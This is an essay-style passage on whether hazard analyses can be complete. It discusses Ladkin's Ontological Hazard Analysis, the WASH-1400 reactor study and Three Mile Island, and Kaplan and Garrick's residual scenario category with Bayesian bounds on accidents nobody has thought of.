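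A bound is much harder to find when the source of harm can multiply. In the late 1990s, a German company modified a common soil bacterium to turn plant waste into alcohol. When researchers in Oregon added the live bacterium to soil where wheat was growing, the plants died within two weeks. Scientists disputed the lead researcher's later warnings of worldwide crop damage, and nobody released the organism. But if it had been able to spread as she feared, keeping a smaller stock would have offered little protection. Similarly, the amount of software has little to do with the harm it can do, which depends on what it can control. AI developers who argue that a model cannot cause a catastrophe by any route are also relying on a bound, in this case on the model's abilities.

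## The view that a list can be complete relative to a written model

Ladkin (2016) thinks engineers dismiss completeness too quickly. In *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Ladkin found it odd that people call completeness impossible when hazard teams spend so much time discussing whether their analysis is complete. Ladkin advises stating an objective criterion, showing that the list includes every hazard that meets it, and then working out what kinds of phenomena the criterion leaves out.

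Suppose again that U is the set of hazards a system really has and H is the list. Let L be the set of hazards that a chosen vocabulary can express. An analyst can sometimes prove that H contains everything in L, but can only try to describe what sort of hazards might be in U but outside L. Baybutt's claim that no method can identify every accident is about the whole of U, so Baybutt and Ladkin can both be right.

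### Starting from a description people can judge

Ladkin's method, Ontological Analysis, takes its name from "ontology", the term computer scientists use for an inventory of the things in some domain. It works like this:

1. The analyst chooses a representation of the system, such as a drawing, and lists every object in it, the properties of each object and the relations between them. These terms form a small formal language.
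2. The analyst looks for every accident or hazard that the language can express, usually by applying HAZOP guide words to each term.
3. For each hazard, the analyst works out the causes by asking whether the accident would still have happened without a given factor. The analyst then adds a countermeasure and repeats the causal analysis on the changed system.
4. The analyst adds a little detail, defines the old terms by means of the new ones, and goes through the steps again.

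The fourth step relies on a mathematical notion called refinement. A detailed specification refines a simpler one if the simpler one permits every behaviour the detailed one permits. If an analyst starts from specification S₀ and proves that S₁ refines S₀, S₂ refines S₁, and so on up to the finished design Sₙ, then Sₙ rules out everything that S₀ rules out. Each refinement has to be small, even trivial, to keep the proof manageable. Any doubt about whether the requirements are complete then concerns only S₀, which should be short enough for people to judge by reading it.

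Ladkin developed this idea in the mid-1990s, when a group at Bielefeld worked with a telecommunications laboratory in Montreal to verify a mobile-phone protocol called RLP1. At the time, people usually thought of properties that a protocol ought to have and proved each one, but they couldn't tell whether they had thought of enough. The group started instead from a first-in, first-out buffer, or queue, which is a sequence of items with one operation that adds an item at the back and another that removes an item from the front. A reliable channel behaves like this, delivering messages in the order they were sent. Dirk Henkel then wrote the chain of specifications from the queue down to the protocol and proved every refinement by hand, over some 100 pages. The Montreal team checked the working implementation against a specification that was only informally equivalent to the last one in the chain,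 so the formal proof did not extend to the implementation.

The best argument for starting with a model as simple as the queue is that its omissions are easy to see. A channel that delivers every message in the right order satisfies the queue even if the messages arrive an hour late or a stranger can listen in. An engineer who cares about delay or secrecy can see within a minute that the queue doesn't cover them, but would have far more trouble noticing this in the finished protocol.

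### Two case studies

Stuphorn, Sieker and Ladkin, in *Dependable Risk Analysis for Systems with E/E/PE Components*, applied the method to systems that contain software. Sieker analysed the German rules for quiet single-track railways without signals, where a dispatcher gives trains permission to proceed by exchanging messages with the crews. The starting vocabulary had two kinds of object, trains and blocks of track, and three relations. A train can be in a block, have the right to be there under the dispatcher's control, or have the right to be there on the driver's own responsibility. Sieker used logic to reduce 256 possible statements to a couple of dozen that differed in meaning, then used knowledge of railways to pick out six that concerned safety. One of the six was that if a train is in a block, no other train may be in that block under the dispatcher's control.

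These six requirements are complete in a strong sense, because the analysts went through every rule that could be written in the language. They could do so only because the language was tiny. With n yes-or-no facts there are 2ⁿ possible situations, and a rule either permits or forbids each one, so there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible rules. Three facts allow 256 rules, four allow 65,536 and five allow more than four billion. *Objects, Properties, Relations, Assertions*, a textbook chapter on the method, warns that a full enumeration probably requires an extremely simple starting level.

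Later levels added stations, requests for clearance and messages, and a programmer turned the last level into code with a proof that the code matched it. The remaining risks included the compiler, the hardware and the people using the system. The starting vocabulary also doesn't cover broken rails, and a train can derail on one without violating any of the six requirements.

Stuphorn's second case study was a communications bus for cars, the shared wiring through which pedals, steering and brakes exchange messages. The vocabulary was too large for a full enumeration, so Stuphorn used guide words. Fourteen terms and thirteen guide words gave 182 possible deviations, of which 59 were meaningful. Many deviations needed words that the vocabulary lacked, and Stuphorn added these at the next level. The first version of the vocabulary could express 32 percent of the deviations, the second 84 percent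 and the third 95 percent. This is a useful way to find missing words, but the percentages count only deviations that the analysis generated, so they don't measure what share of the real bus's faults the vocabulary can express.

*Case Study*, a companion chapter on a similar bus, shows that the guide words still require much judgement. Applied to a message's content, "no" might mean that the whole message has vanished or that only its useful part has, and the analyst must decide which. The chapter defines a lost message as one that was sent but not received by its intended receiver and is no longer on the bus. It defines a corrupted message as one whose content differs from the original. Both definitions are precise, but they assume that a message has only one content at a time. In some known faults, one device reads a borderline electrical signal as a 1 while another reads it as a 0. The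 chapter sets these faults aside at the first level. In the group's experience, a hazard missed at one level is likely to turn up at a later one, though the chapter concedes that there are "no theoretical grounds" for this.

### The stirred tank in eight properties

For the tank described earlier, a reasonable starting requirement is that the pressure of the mixture never exceeds what the vessel can hold. Everyone on the team can agree with that. Suppose the next level has six objects:

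| Object | Properties |
|---|---|
| Vessel | Intact |
| Mixture | Temperature, pressure, quantity |
| Feed valve | Open |
| Cooling valve | Open |
| Stirrer | Turning |
| Bursting disc | Intact |

Combining eight properties with the eleven guide words in Guiochet's list gives 88 candidate hazards. Some are familiar, such as "mixture, temperature, more", while others, such as "vessel, intact, early", mean nothing. If about a third are meaningful, as in the car study, the team has just under 30 to discuss. A reviewer can check that all 88 have an entry and read the reason for each one the team rejected.

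The tank could still explode the way T2's did. The mixture is a single thing in this vocabulary, so no statement can describe one part of it reacting with another.

Adding the solvent as a seventh object, with one property (its quantity) and one relation (it mixes with the first ingredient), enlarges the grid by 22 cells to 110. One of the new cells combines "mixes with" and the guide words "as well as", which in HAZOP mean that the intended thing happens together with something else. So the team has to consider whether the solvent could do anything to the ingredient besides mix with it. The second reaction now has a place on the list, but so far only as a question.

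The team could still give the wrong answer. T2's laboratory tests never got hot enough to start the second reaction, so a chemist with those results could honestly write "no other effect". If a more detailed level replaced "other effect" with "reacts at temperature T", the entry for 400°F would stay blank until somebody ran the test. But the method doesn't require the team to include T in the vocabulary.

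Somebody also has to think of adding the solvent to the list of objects. That should be easy here, because the solvent is in the recipe and a reviewer can check the list against it. But at Seveso, the object that mattered was the hot, dry upper wall of the reactor. An analyst working from a diagram or a recipe would have little reason to treat that part of the wall as a separate object with its own temperature.

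### A published tank with a mistake in it

Another chapter of the textbook, *OHA of a Pressure Tank*, analyzes a similar vessel with 18 objects, including pipes, valves and a pressure sensor. The analysis excludes sabotage, and on that basis the tank can rupture only after sustained overpressure. The chapter also mentions a weak riveted joint that might fail at a high but acceptable pressure. The analysis at this level doesn't cover rivets because they are not on the diagram. In an exercise at the end, the reader adds the joints between the pipes and the tank and works out which new accidents the larger vocabulary can describe.

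The tank has two vents, but the first version of the design includes nothing to open them when the pressure rises. The author therefore connects the pressure sensor to a computer, which opens one vent, and to a warning light, which prompts an operator to open the other. The author then breaks the causal links in the diagram one at a time and wrongly concludes that the tank can tolerate any single failure. In the design as described, one sensor sends both signals, so if it stays off, the computer gives no command, the light doesn't come on and both vents remain closed.

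This mistake partly supports Ladkin. The author wrote down the model and the rule for testing it, so a reader can find the error in a few minutes without knowing anything about chemical plants. An experienced engineer's unexplained assurance that the vents were independent would have been much harder to check. But a claim to have gone through every case is only as reliable as the checking, which somebody did by hand in this example.

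### Jackson, Leveson and Sanders

There is little independent evidence of how the method performs. Ladkin describes one episode from October 2010, when Daniel Jackson, a computer scientist at MIT, reported on another mailing list that a formal analysis had revealed omissions in a hazard analysis from a book by Nancy Leveson, the developer of STPA. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method to the same example and found features that Jackson had missed too. Ladkin's brief account doesn't say what they were or whether they were serious.

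If the account is right, Jackson's result shows that a formal analysis can find gaps in an expert's published work. Sanders's result suggests that formality isn't enough, because Jackson's analysis was formal too. Both analysts could have reasoned correctly from models that included different things. Sanders may have had the better method, or may have benefited from being the third to look. The episode doesn't show that a fourth analyst would have found nothing.

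Jackson's talk *How to Prevent Disasters* (2010) gives a plainer example of a missing object. The Therac-25 was a radiation-therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, partly because of errors in its software. According to Jackson's slides, the manufacturer's 1983 fault tree left out software, yet it gave a probability of 10⁻¹¹ that the computer would select the wrong energy. That probability may have been calculated correctly from the failures the tree did include.

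### The debate of January 2016

Ladkin defended completeness in a discussion started by Matthew Squair, an engineer whose project was about to commit to a large programme of functional hazard analysis. In this technique, a team lists what the system is supposed to do and considers what would happen if each function failed. Squair asked whether the technique finds all the hazards it should.

Paul Bennett replied that engineers only have to do their best, and that however complete a list seems, the system can probably still produce a new hazard. Drew Rae of Griffith University objected more precisely, separating whether anything lies outside the analysis from whether the analysis is complete on its own terms. The second question has a definite answer, in theory, if and only if the analysts can build a complete causal model of the system for the properties they care about and keep it accurate.

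The condition that the model be accurate is easy to overlook. T2 changed its batch size partway through production, so a correct model of the early batches could have been wrong for the later ones. Rae had seen one team finish a functional analysis two years after the design was final. Rae added in a later message that the real world and our understanding of it both keep changing, and the Airbus engineer Alvery Grazebrook quoted that message with approval.

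Ladkin answered that, as far as he knew, neither critic had ever carried out an Ontological Hazard Analysis, as the method is now called. He added that people had been saying for thirty years that formal methods don't work, yet several firms now routinely deliver critical software that is demonstrably free of run-time errors. The comparison is limited because run-time errors, such as dividing by zero, are a defined class of faults in a program whose full text is available, and no comparable text exists for a chemical plant.

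Rae then argued that the more effort people put into making a model analysable, the less it resembles the real world, and the greater the chance that the danger lies outside it altogether. Rae compared Ladkin to a homeopath who complains that nobody will test the latest preparation, and wanted evidence that companies using the method build better systems. Rae did not think it was enough for advocates to choose the people and the problem and then declare the results great. Rae said less about evidence for the other side, and had admitted in the first message to relying on opinion and experience.

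Martyn Thomas (not the Thomas who co-wrote the STPA handbook) disputed the trade-off. He agreed that engineers must first satisfy themselves that they understand what they are trying to build, and that nobody can fully formalize some of the steps involved. But he argued that once they have done this, writing the results in a formal language can't weaken them and will probably reveal contradictions and oversights. If engineers can't describe some part formally, that is a useful warning that they don't understand it well enough.

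Thomas is right about a team that has already tested the chemistry and walked round the plant, but Rae's worry applies to a team that simplifies its description of the plant to fit the language, or that spends its budget on proofs when it needed laboratory tests. Stuphorn and colleagues report spending 18 person-months on a third study, a security analysis of a system for downloading settings to cars. They agreed on a threat model with their clients and derived what they describe as a complete set of attack patterns for it. Nobody knows what the same effort spent on attempted break-ins would have found. The case studies show that the method works in practice, but none of them includes a second team using ordinary HAZOP on the same system, so they don't meet Rae's demand.

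Ladkin did not accept that burden of proof. In Ladkin's experience, many people who carry out hazard analyses commercially want relative completeness and need a way to demonstrate it objectively to third parties such as safety assessors.

### What changes when the doubt concerns the model

An assessor who receives a list of 800 hazards can do little to check its completeness except try to think of an 801st. With a written model, the assessor can check whether a few dozen objects, properties and relations are the right ones, which is a smaller task and makes outside knowledge easier to apply. A chemist who has never attended a HAZOP can still notice that the solvent is missing. Correcting the model can also reveal more hazards than correcting the list directly. Adding the solvent to the tank's vocabulary produced 22 new candidates at once, including some the chemist might not have thought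 of.

The model also lets the team say what its analysis leaves out. For the tank, the team could write that it had considered every guide-word deviation in eight properties of six objects, but not reactions within the mixture, people standing in the yard, or sabotage. A regulator who knows that reactions were left out can ask for a test at higher temperatures, so this statement is much more useful than a general warning that some hazards may be missing.

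A team can always make its list complete relative to a model by reducing the model's vocabulary. If the tank's vocabulary had only one object with one property, the full list would have 11 candidates, and a team could finish it in a morning. A claim of completeness is therefore only as strong as the evidence that the vocabulary is good enough. A short model is also easier to check for errors than for omissions. People who have worked from the same drawing for years may all fail to notice what it leaves out, even if it has only six objects.

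The list of exclusions has the same weakness. It can include "reactions within the mixture" only if someone realizes that the vocabulary treats the mixture as a single thing. Nobody could have written "fatigue in this alloy with these rivets in salty air" among the exclusions for the Aloha Airlines 737, though an engineer might have written "metal fatigue outside the conditions we tested". Broad exclusions like that one are often true and worth stating, but they don't identify which test to run next.

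### Models that take the faults as given

Many engineers use formal models for safety work, which is called model-based safety assessment. They describe a system and its possible faults in a modelling language, and software generates fault trees or checks whether the system stays safe when parts fail. This removes much of the tedious and error-prone work of tracing combinations by hand. A computer can go through the four million triple failures in a plant with 100 components, too many for any team to discuss.

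In *Characterizing the Identity of Model-based Safety Assessment*, Sun, Gautham and colleagues (2022) reviewed the field to determine which activities define it. They excluded hazard identification from the core activities because models can organize the hazards that experts have found but cannot identify them in the first place. Many approaches start from given hazards or causes. Engineers who draw a fault tree by hand have to look for causes as they go, but Sun and colleagues report that most model-based approaches remove this search through automation without proposing a replacement. The software then searches exhaustively, but only through the faults somebody has entered.

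They also describe a trade-off that resembles Rae's. Some engineers inject faults directly into the design model, which guarantees that the safety analysis matches the design. But each fault must then be a deviation from behaviour already in that model, and some faults may not fit. Others write a separate safety model, which can include stranger behaviour but may no longer match the system the designers are building. Researchers have done relatively little work on faults that pass between parts with no intended connection, such as when an engine bursts and damages whatever is nearby.

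The field also focuses heavily on failures, so it can miss accidents like the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, in which every part worked as specified. Sun and colleagues mention one attempt to add an STPA-based search for such causes, but say such studies are rare. To test their definition of the field, they examined one recent paper in detail. The paper modelled how faults spread, found the smallest combinations of faults that would violate a safety requirement and calculated their probabilities, but had no step for identifying hazards or their causes.

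## The view that unlisted scenarios can be given a probability

A computer can calculate the probability of every accident in a model, but a government that licenses nuclear reactors also needs to know how much risk the model omits. Some engineers think they can estimate the omitted risk too. They accept that nobody can list every accident, and aim for significant completeness, meaning that the missing accidents add little to the total risk. They developed their case during a dispute over the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 American report that engineers usually call WASH-1400.

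### The first estimate for a whole reactor

*WASH-1400* (Bartel, 2016), a history written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), describes a 1953 attempt to estimate the probability of a reactor disaster. General Electric then ran the reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, that made plutonium for nuclear weapons. Its statistics director there proposed treating a disaster as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, estimating the probability of each link and combining the results. Eight months later the company concluded that it could not get realistic figures, partly because its staff had difficulty imagining all the paths to failure.

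Later attempts went no better. In 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which both promoted and regulated nuclear power, published an estimate of the harm a worst-case accident would do. Some of the experts it consulted refused to say how likely such an accident was, because any number would imply that the likelihood could be known. In the mid-1960s a contractor estimated the probability of a major accident at between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹⁶ per reactor per year. At the lower figure, a reactor would run for an average of about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having one. The Commission recognized that the contractor had no good way to estimate the probability of accidents in which one cause disables several safeguards, and left the work unpublished.

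WASH-1400 was a far larger effort, in which Norman Rasmussen, a professor of nuclear engineering at MIT, and Saul Levine of the Atomic Energy Commission led a team of more than 50 people for three years. They combined fault trees with event trees, which run in the opposite direction. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether it works. Each path through the tree is one accident sequence. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and a fault tree gives the emergency pumps a 1 in 100 chance of failing when needed, the sequence in which both fail occurs once in 100,000 years.

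The team added up the probabilities of the sequences that would melt the core, the part of the reactor that holds the fuel, and got about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It had studied only two reactors in detail but applied its results to 100, which together would have one core melt every 200 years on average. Dixy Lee Ray, who then chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, told Congress in 1974 that a major accident was about as likely as drawing four of a kind twice in poker. Poker odds can be calculated exactly because all 52 cards in the deck are known, but nobody had a comparably complete list of what could go wrong in a reactor.

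### What the Lewis report asked of a list

In 1977, after a congressman complained that WASH-1400 gave a misleading impression of certainty, the NRC appointed seven experts, chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis, to review it. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended using it more widely, but found that WASH-1400 greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The reviewers could not tell whether its core-melt figure was too high or too low.

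They wrote that it is "conceptually impossible to be complete in a mathematical sense" when listing sequences. They judged a list by whether analysts can show with reasonable assurance that it omits only small contributions to the overall risk. They called a contribution significant if it changed that risk by a factor of two or more.

This sets a numerical threshold for significant completeness. If the listed sequences add up to 1 in 20,000 a year, the missing ones are significant only if they add up to at least another 1 in 20,000.

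Some omissions were deliberate, because the team had dropped many sequences as too improbable to matter. Anyone can check such a decision by roughly estimating the probability of each dropped sequence and adding up the estimates. Lewis and colleagues saw no reason to doubt the team's assurance that the sum was small, though they did not verify it. But they remained unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little as the team had concluded.

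Sequences that nobody had thought of were harder to assess, and the panel split over them. Some members pointed out that in the three years since publication, nobody had found a new sequence that would double or triple the risk. They added that reactors had run for several hundred reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), and that the core-melt figure was less than a hundred times below the rate that this record could rule out. If WASH-1400 had missed a major route to a core melt, they argued, the early stages of that route should perhaps have begun to show up. These members concluded that missing sequences might multiply the risk by a small factor at most, and not by ten or more.

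The early stages of an accident, or precursors, are useful evidence because they occur more often than the accident itself. Suppose an unlisted route leads to a core melt once in 1,000 reactor-years, and its early stages occur ten times as often. In 300 reactor-years the early stages should occur about three times, and the chance of seeing none is only 5 percent. The chance of seeing no core melt from this route in the same period is 74 percent, so the record of core melts alone would provide little evidence about it.

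But precursors help only if somebody recognizes them, and the panel conceded that some might have gone unrecognized. It named one possible exception, a fire at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama in 1975. According to Bartel, that fire affected more than 1,600 cables, 628 of them important to safety. Other members of the panel had "a nagging uncertainty that something will turn up". The physicist Frank von Hippel went further. He questioned whether the method could ever give high confidence that a core melt was much less likely than the limit set by experience, for anything as complex as a nuclear plant.

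The nuclear industry thought the panel was too pessimistic. *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, a report for the industry's Electric Power Research Institute, concluded that WASH-1400's core-melt estimate was most likely twelve times too high and, at worst, less than four times too low. In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary.

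### Three Mile Island

Two months later, on March 28, 1979, part of the core melted in Unit 2 of the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Pumps in the secondary cooling system, which carries heat away from the reactor, had stopped, and an unauthorized maintenance procedure kept the backup pumps from delivering water. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened as designed but then failed to close, although the control panel indicated that it had. Coolant escaped through the valve while the operators misread what was happening and turned off pumps that the reactor needed.

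Bartel compares the accident with WASH-1400 in enough detail to show which parts the team had covered.

| Part of the accident | Had the WASH-1400 team covered it? |
|---|---|
| A small loss of coolant damages the core | Yes, and it had ranked small losses as more important than engineers had supposed |
| Operators' errors contribute to the accident | Yes, as a general cause |
| Operators misread an instrument and turn off pumps they need | No |
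| The containment building keeps most of the radioactive material in | Yes |
| The accident happens in this make of reactor | No, it had studied a reactor from a different manufacturer |

Whether the Three Mile Island accident was on the list therefore depends on how specifically one describes it. The list did include a small loss of coolant made worse by operators. But an engineer who reads that entry will probably install emergency pumps, which the plant already had. Preventing the accident also required realizing that instrument readings could lead trained operators to turn the pumps off, and no entry pointed to that possibility.

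The team's broader entries could still have helped if people had acted on them. In September 1978, six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that WASH-1400 had identified small losses of coolant and human error as important, yet the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect this. There had also been a precursor in September 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer. A relief valve stuck open and operators turned off emergency pumps, but the reactor was at low power and the core was not harmed. The optimists on the panel expected to see this kind of evidence if an important route was missing, and the Davis-Besse incident had already happened when they wrote that they saw none.

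The accident was also a weak test of the core-melt figure. American commercial reactors had by then run for about 400 reactor-years. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2 percent. WASH-1400 gave its results an uncertainty of a factor of five, and at the pessimistic end of that range the chance was nearly 10 percent. If the figure was twelve times too high, as was most likely according to the industry's report, the chance was well under 1 percent.

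These percentages make the estimates look optimistic, but the calculation dates from just after an accident, when any safety record looks worst. It also counts Three Mile Island as a core melt, although only part of the core melted and the fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, a study from Los Alamos Scientific Laboratory, instead used WASH-1400's probability for a release of radioactivity like the one that occurred, and found it consistent with the accident. A wide range of probabilities would have been consistent with a single event in 400 reactor-years.

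Tom Wellock, the NRC's historian, writes in the agency's *The Reactor Safety Study* that this kind of analysis had been dead for two months when the Three Mile Island accident revived it, because commissions that investigated the accident called for greater use of it. Bartel quotes a 2015 lecture in which Robert Budnitz, who had served on the Lewis panel, said that after 40 years there were no important accident sequences that WASH-1400 had missed.

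If that is right, it is the best evidence that a large, well-funded team can approach significant completeness. But the claim holds only for accidents that began with the plant at full power, which were the kind the team set out to analyse. Studies of other operating conditions, and fuller studies of fires, earthquakes and floods, came later. The claim is also supported by forty years of further experience. Nobody could have known in 1978 that the list would hold up so well, and a regulator has to decide before such experience exists.

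### A row for everything else

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, tried to answer the objection with mathematics. Both were risk consultants in California, and Garrick had drawn some of the first detailed fault trees for a nuclear reactor. They defined a risk as the answer to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each scenario then gives a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where s is the scenario, p its probability and x the damage. For the stirred tank, one triplet is "cooling is lost and the disc stays shut", 1 in 100,000 a year, and "the tank bursts". The risk is the whole set:

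R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), … , (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

They preferred this set to the common formula of probability times consequence, which treats a rare disaster as equal to a frequent nuisance.

They then imagined a critic of WASH-1400 who argues that its results can't be trusted, however careful the work, because the true list of scenarios is infinite and any analysis is finite. They granted that the critic had a point about the method, and added one more row, s_(N+1), for all the scenarios nobody has thought of. This residual category makes the list logically complete.

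Kaplan and Garrick admitted that this looks like a trick, but defended it because it replaces an emotional question ("What about the things you have not thought of?") with one that analysts can work on, namely what probability to assign to the extra row. The *Fault Tree Handbook* could fill a similar row in its amplifier table from experience of how often amplifiers fail. Kaplan and Garrick needed other evidence for the residual category. They observed that one piece is always available, which is that no scenario in this category has happened yet, because analysts would have listed any that had.

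They used Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, to turn this fact into a number. They used "frequency" to mean how often something would happen over a very long run, and "probability" to mean a degree of belief. An analyst starts with a prior, which is a spread of belief over the possible frequencies. The analyst then multiplies the belief in each frequency by how probable the evidence would be if that frequency were true, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. This shifts belief away from frequencies that make the evidence unlikely.

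### What years without an accident can show

Suppose unlisted accidents happen at random, at an average of λ a year. The probability of seeing none in T years is e^(−λT). It is 5 percent when λT is about 3, so T years without an unlisted accident rule out, with 95 percent confidence, any rate above about 3/T a year. An analyst who starts by treating every rate as equally believable gets the same bound from Bayes' theorem.

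| Years without an unlisted accident | Upper bound on their rate (95 percent) |
|---|---|
| 60,000 | 1 in 20,000 a year |
| 300 | 1 in 100 a year |
| 30 | 1 in 10 a year |
| 3 | 1 a year |
| 0 | None |

The Lewis panel had a record of several hundred reactor-years. If the figure was 300, the record could rule out unlisted core melts more frequent than 1 in 100 a year, which is 200 times WASH-1400's figure for all the listed ones. The panel's own standard was that missing sequences should not double the risk. Meeting it would require lowering the bound to 1 in 20,000, which would take 60,000 reactor-years, or 600 years for a fleet of 100 reactors. Von Hippel was therefore right about the record of core melts alone. The more hopeful members had to rely on precursors and on their confidence in the team's engineering.

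The bottom row matters most for a new kind of system. 3/T grows without limit as T approaches zero, so the record rules out nothing on the first day of operation. Bayes' theorem still gives an answer then, but it is just the prior.

Even after 300 years without an unlisted accident, the estimated accident rate can depend mostly on the prior, the analyst's initial opinion. In one simple version of the calculation, the prior works like extra years without an accident. An analyst who initially expects one unlisted accident in 20,000 years adds the 300 observed years and estimates one in 20,300 years. One who initially expects one in 100 years ends at one in 400, and one who treats all rates as equally believable ends at one in 300. The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of nearly 70, although all three analysts have seen the same record.

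Kaplan and Garrick would reply that priors are not arbitrary, because they held that two rational people with exactly the same information must assign the same probabilities. This principle has some practical use for an ordinary scenario. In their example, an analyst estimating how often the turbine at a particular plant will shut itself down can base the prior on how often that has happened at similar plants. This method doesn't help with the residual category because, by their own account, its count is zero at every plant. The analyst has only general knowledge of reactors to use, and Kaplan and Garrick gave no rule for converting that into a rate.

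The WASH-1400 team's calculation for control rods had already shown how much can depend on such a choice. The team needed the probability that three neighbouring rods, which shut down the nuclear reaction, would all fail to go in. A single rod fails about once in 10,000 tries. If the rods fail independently, all three fail once in a trillion tries. If one failure in a hundred has a cause that disables all three, they all fail once in a million tries. The team did not know which model was right, so it multiplied the two probabilities and took the square root, which gave one in a billion. An ordinary average would have given one in two million, 500 times higher. Lewis and colleagues wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

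They also explained that averaging over several models, weighting each by the probability that it is correct, is sound only if the set of models is exhaustive. So the analyst faces the same kind of completeness problem with models as with accidents. For cases like the control rods, they advised against giving a single number and preferred upper and lower bounds.

They did defend the use of expert opinion in general. Experienced engineers can judge fairly well how often familiar parts fail, and WASH-1400 could not have produced any numbers without such judgements. In their view, only a complete lack of experience might lead to major errors, and they gave the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel as an example. A residual category for a new technology is even harder to judge, because engineers know what a pressure vessel is but not which scenarios the category contains.

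### The count is always zero

A further problem with the evidence Kaplan and Garrick proposed is that analysts add each unlisted accident to the list after it happens, which keeps the residual category's count at zero. The upper bound on the rate of such accidents therefore keeps falling, however often the list proves incomplete. Suppose a fleet of plants has a completely new kind of accident once every 100 years. After 500 years there have been about five, but the residual category is still empty. Applied mechanically, the formula gives an upper bound of 3/500, or 0.6 percent a year, although the real rate has been 1 percent all along.

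There is some reason to stop counting a new kind of accident as unlisted once it has been added to the list. Engineers can then guard against it, and the scenarios still unlisted may well have a lower total rate than before. But the resulting count of zero discards the history of additions, which is the best evidence of how much is still missing. Five additions in 500 years, all in the first 100, suggest that the list is nearly complete. If the additions are evenly spread or becoming more frequent, the list is still missing a good deal.

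A better test is to freeze the list and count later accidents that don't fit it. This count can be above zero. For WASH-1400 the test would begin in October 1975, since the team already knew about earlier accidents and could include them. By March 1979 the test would have run for less than four years, much less than the 400 reactor-years might suggest. The count also depends on how detailed the list is, as Three Mile Island showed. Someone has to decide in advance what counts as a new entry, because afterwards it is easy to find an old entry that more or less fits.

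Serious accidents are too rare to give a useful count, but plants also have many minor upsets. Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good worked out a way to use such data during their wartime code-breaking. The share of future events that will be of a new kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of events. If plants have recorded 200 upsets, and 10 of those were the only ones of their kind, about 5 percent of future upsets should be new. The method requires no prior and no guess at how many kinds exist. It does assume that future upsets will come from the same mixture as past ones, so a change in the design or the fuel weakens it. It also gives the share of events that will be new, which says little about how harmful they will be. (Another approach estimates what is missing from the overlap between two teams' lists.)

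### How bad "other" might be

Each triplet also needs a consequence, and nobody knows the consequence for the residual category. Kaplan and Garrick allowed for uncertain damage by having analysts assign probabilities to pairs of frequency and damage. A record with no events can put a limit on the estimated frequency of unlisted accidents, but it contains no information about their severity, so the probabilities for damage have to come entirely from opinion.

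This matters because the category can include very different scenarios. In the tank, "other" might include both a jammed valve that spoils a batch and the violent second reaction that destroyed T2's plant. Suppose there are 100 equally likely unlisted scenarios, 99 of which cost $10,000 each while the last costs $100 million. The average cost is about $1 million, and nearly all of it comes from the last scenario. An analyst who based an estimate on a typical unlisted accident would underestimate the average cost by a factor of about 100.

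For some systems, engineers can put an upper limit on the damage without knowing the scenario. For example, the energy stored in a tank limits the size of any explosion. If the worst possible explosion would kill everyone within a known distance, and there have been 300 years without an unlisted accident, then the chance of an unlisted accident causing that outcome is at most 1 in 100 a year. This bound may be too pessimistic to be of much use, but it doesn't depend on a guess about the average damage. Where the damage has no known limit, a bound on frequency alone does not limit the risk.

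### Every alternative has a gap too

Kaplan and Garrick also answered their imagined critic without relying on Bayes' theorem. The critic concludes that society should not build nuclear reactors because the list of their dangers is incomplete. They replied that society would then have to do something else, such as burn coal or use less electricity, and the list of dangers for that choice is incomplete too. Since the limitation applies to every option, it cannot be a reason to choose one over another. Lewis and colleagues made a related recommendation, that the government should assess the risks of other ways to generate electricity.

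The reply defeats the critic's argument as stated, because a standard that no option can meet cannot help anyone choose. However, the gaps may differ in size. Suppose one technology has run for 300 plant-years and another for 100,000, both without an unlisted disaster. The formula gives upper bounds of 1 in 100 and about 1 in 33,000 per plant-year on the chance of such a disaster. If the possible damage is similar, a cautious person has a reason, independent of either list, to prefer the technology with the longer record. The possible damage may also differ, for example if one option can damage only a single site and the other can contaminate a region.

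A long record can also be falsely reassuring, because it includes only harms that people notice and trace to their source. People burned coal on an industrial scale for well over a century before most governments treated its effect on the climate as a danger. The harm built up without any single event that would have appeared in accident records, so the count of unlisted disasters would have stayed at zero.

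### Completeness uncertainty

Risk analysts now call the doubt about what a model leaves out "completeness uncertainty". In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a conference address given decades after the paper with Kaplan, Garrick (2018) named incompleteness as the leading criticism of quantitative risk analysis. Garrick attributed this to practice rather than to the limits of knowledge, arguing that analysts already have the skills to produce fuller assessments but don't use them, because regulations don't require it and many decision-makers believe that complying with the regulations is enough.

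Garrick said the owner of a ten-billion-dollar nuclear plant should want an analysis that includes contamination of the surrounding land, accidents involving several reactors at once, failures of roads and communications, sabotage, and the ways operators might recover control. He said one reactor at Fukushima lost its cooling because people did not fully understand how its valves would behave under degraded conditions.

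Analysts know about all of these omissions, and a company could deal with most of them by paying for more work. Kaplan and Garrick's residual category is for scenarios nobody has thought of, so these omissions do not belong in it. The two are easy to confuse when one term covers both. An analyst can make a rough estimate for a known omission, as the WASH-1400 team did for the sequences it dropped, and a reviewer can check that estimate.

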